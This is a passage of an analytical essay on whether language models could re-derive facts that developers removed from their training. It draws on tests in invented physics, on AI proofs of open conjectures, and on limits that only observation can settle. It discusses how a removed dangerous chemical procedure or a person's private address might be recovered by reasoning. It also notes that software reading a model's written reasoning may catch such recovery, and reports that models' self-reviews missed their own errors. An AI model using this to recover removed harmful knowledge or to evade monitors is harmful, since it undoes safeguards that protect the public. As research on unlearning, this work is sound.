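Failures by models of this size are not very informative either, because such models also fail at problems that take far fewer steps than deriving relativity. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of modern text, about four times as many as talkie had. It then gave them three people's birth years, told them which other person was born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. No model reliably did better than guessing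 among the three years.

Errors in the transcription of old texts are another handicap. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the raw output of software that transcribes scanned pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

The models have also learned some facts about what came later, because modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated documents get into the collections. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train talkie's conversational version, which may have introduced modern ideas. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this risk by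 building their model's training replies almost entirely from words in the historical source passages. Even one footnote about a result would be a serious problem for a claim that a model had rediscovered it.

### Reasoning in invented physics

Researchers can also rule out memory by inventing the laws that the model has to find. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described three worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first, force determines speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops when the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit all decrease by 1% every second.

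The models received 10 to 12 observations of each world in everyday language, but they were never told the rule. They had to infer a set of rules, restate them so that someone else could apply them, predict new cases and then review their work. Each stage was a separate session in which the model saw only its earlier answers. The models were not allowed to use modern terms such as "inertia", even to say that the terms did not apply.

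Each of the three models made five attempts at each world. Six of the 15 attempts passed in the first world, six in the second and none in the third. One mistake anywhere in the first three stages failed the whole attempt. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got all the rules and predictions right every time, but three of its five attempts failed because the list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Without the requirement for a concise, well-organised list, nine of the 15 attempts in that world would have passed.

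In the third world, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They never got the direction of a change wrong, but they got the amount wrong in 23 cases. Most often, they had found a decay law but assumed that it applied to energy, then used ordinary physics to calculate everything else. A spring that starts with a swing of 10 cm should swing 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. If its energy shrank by 1% a second instead, it would still swing about 6.1 cm, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

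In Zhang's test, the models' knowledge of real physics worked against them. A model re-deriving a true result has an advantage, because its remaining knowledge supports the right answer. The test therefore probably understates how well these models could recover removed physics. It also shows the need for outside checks, because when an attempt contained an error, the model's own review failed to report one at least two-thirds of the time.

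Models still struggle when they can run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) tested 11 models in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. Each model chose experiments, studied the objects' paths, and submitted an explanation and a program that implemented the law. The strongest model passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed when they had to discover something hidden, such as invisible particles.

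### Proofs that were in no training text

When people state a problem precisely, the strongest systems have done far more than these tests would suggest. Zhang recounts that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model constructed a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system combining language models with Lean solved nine more of Erdős's problems, including two that had been open for 56 years.

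In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

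Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have memorised them. An open conjecture is like a theorem that a developer has removed perfectly while leaving everything around it in place, because the model has still read the definitions, the related theorems and the techniques that earlier mathematicians tried. Most textbook theorems are much easier to prove than problems that experts failed to solve for decades, so a frontier model that had forgotten one textbook theorem and nothing else could very probably prove it again.

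Yang's test would be harder in one respect, because it also removes the supporting lemmas. A strong model might re-derive them, but each one adds work and another chance of error. The open conjectures can't show how many layers of supporting results a developer would have to remove before the model failed, since nobody removed anything in those cases.

These successes also depend on written reasoning, which the tests of silent inference forbid. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a model that worked for 12 hours to complete a proof in theoretical physics. A chain of facts that a model can't follow when it has to answer at once may be easy when it can write down each step. Quick questions can therefore make a removed result look safer to a developer than it is. But when a model needs a long written derivation to recover something, software that reads its reasoning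 trace may detect the recovery, which it can't do when the model infers the fact silently.

### Who supplies the question

In each of these cases, people had supplied the problem. A conjecture already states the result, leaving only the proof to find. If a user must state a forgotten theorem before a model can prove it, the model recovers only the proof.

In the physics case, Andrew Strominger, a physicist at Harvard, chose a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, because physicists could state it clearly but had not solved it. One OpenAI model proposed the answer and another proved it. This is a more worrying precedent than a proof of a known conjecture, because someone who asks for a substance with certain dangerous properties, like Strominger, has a question without knowing the answer.

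Some researchers think that finding the right starting assumptions is a different kind of task from reasoning from them. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could come up with them. Astronomers knew of a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but they could explain it with an undiscovered planet, so the data gave them little reason to rethink space and time. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, makes a similar distinction in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it is not yet clear whether it can carry out research from start to finish.

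This limit gives a developer little protection if the assumptions stay in the model. Einstein had to invent his assumptions, but a model that has forgotten one consequence of relativity still has them. To rederive that consequence, it only has to do the part of the work that Zahavy thinks a language model could do. The limit would matter more if the developer had also removed the assumptions.

### Results that depend on observation

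A proof cannot establish facts that can only be learned by observation. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) makes this point about new theories. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would settle it regardless of what the universe is like. But a physical theory can be free of contradictions and still not describe our universe.

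The bending of starlight by the Sun is an example. General relativity predicts twice the deflection that a Newtonian calculation gives, and astronomers measured the larger value during the solar eclipse of 1919. A model that had lost every record of such measurements could still calculate both values, but it could not determine from mathematics alone which one astronomers had found. It would probably guess correctly, because so much other text treats relativity as the accepted theory. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove far more evidence than the eclipse reports.

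The same limit applies to dangerous procedures. A model might derive a plausible way to make a toxic substance from ordinary chemistry, but Lean can't check whether the reaction works in a flask. Published yields and reports of failed attempts may therefore be harder to replace than the theory behind them, and removing them could still force an attacker to spend time running experiments.

Private facts depend on observation too, but a model can infer them from hints. A person's posts might mention how long it takes them to walk to a station, a school and a park without giving their address. GPT-3.5's predictions of the distances from City 50337 to other faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, which is too imprecise to find a house. But a model that can write out its reasoning could work through the geometry step by step, so deleting the address while keeping the posts would leave the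 person exposed.
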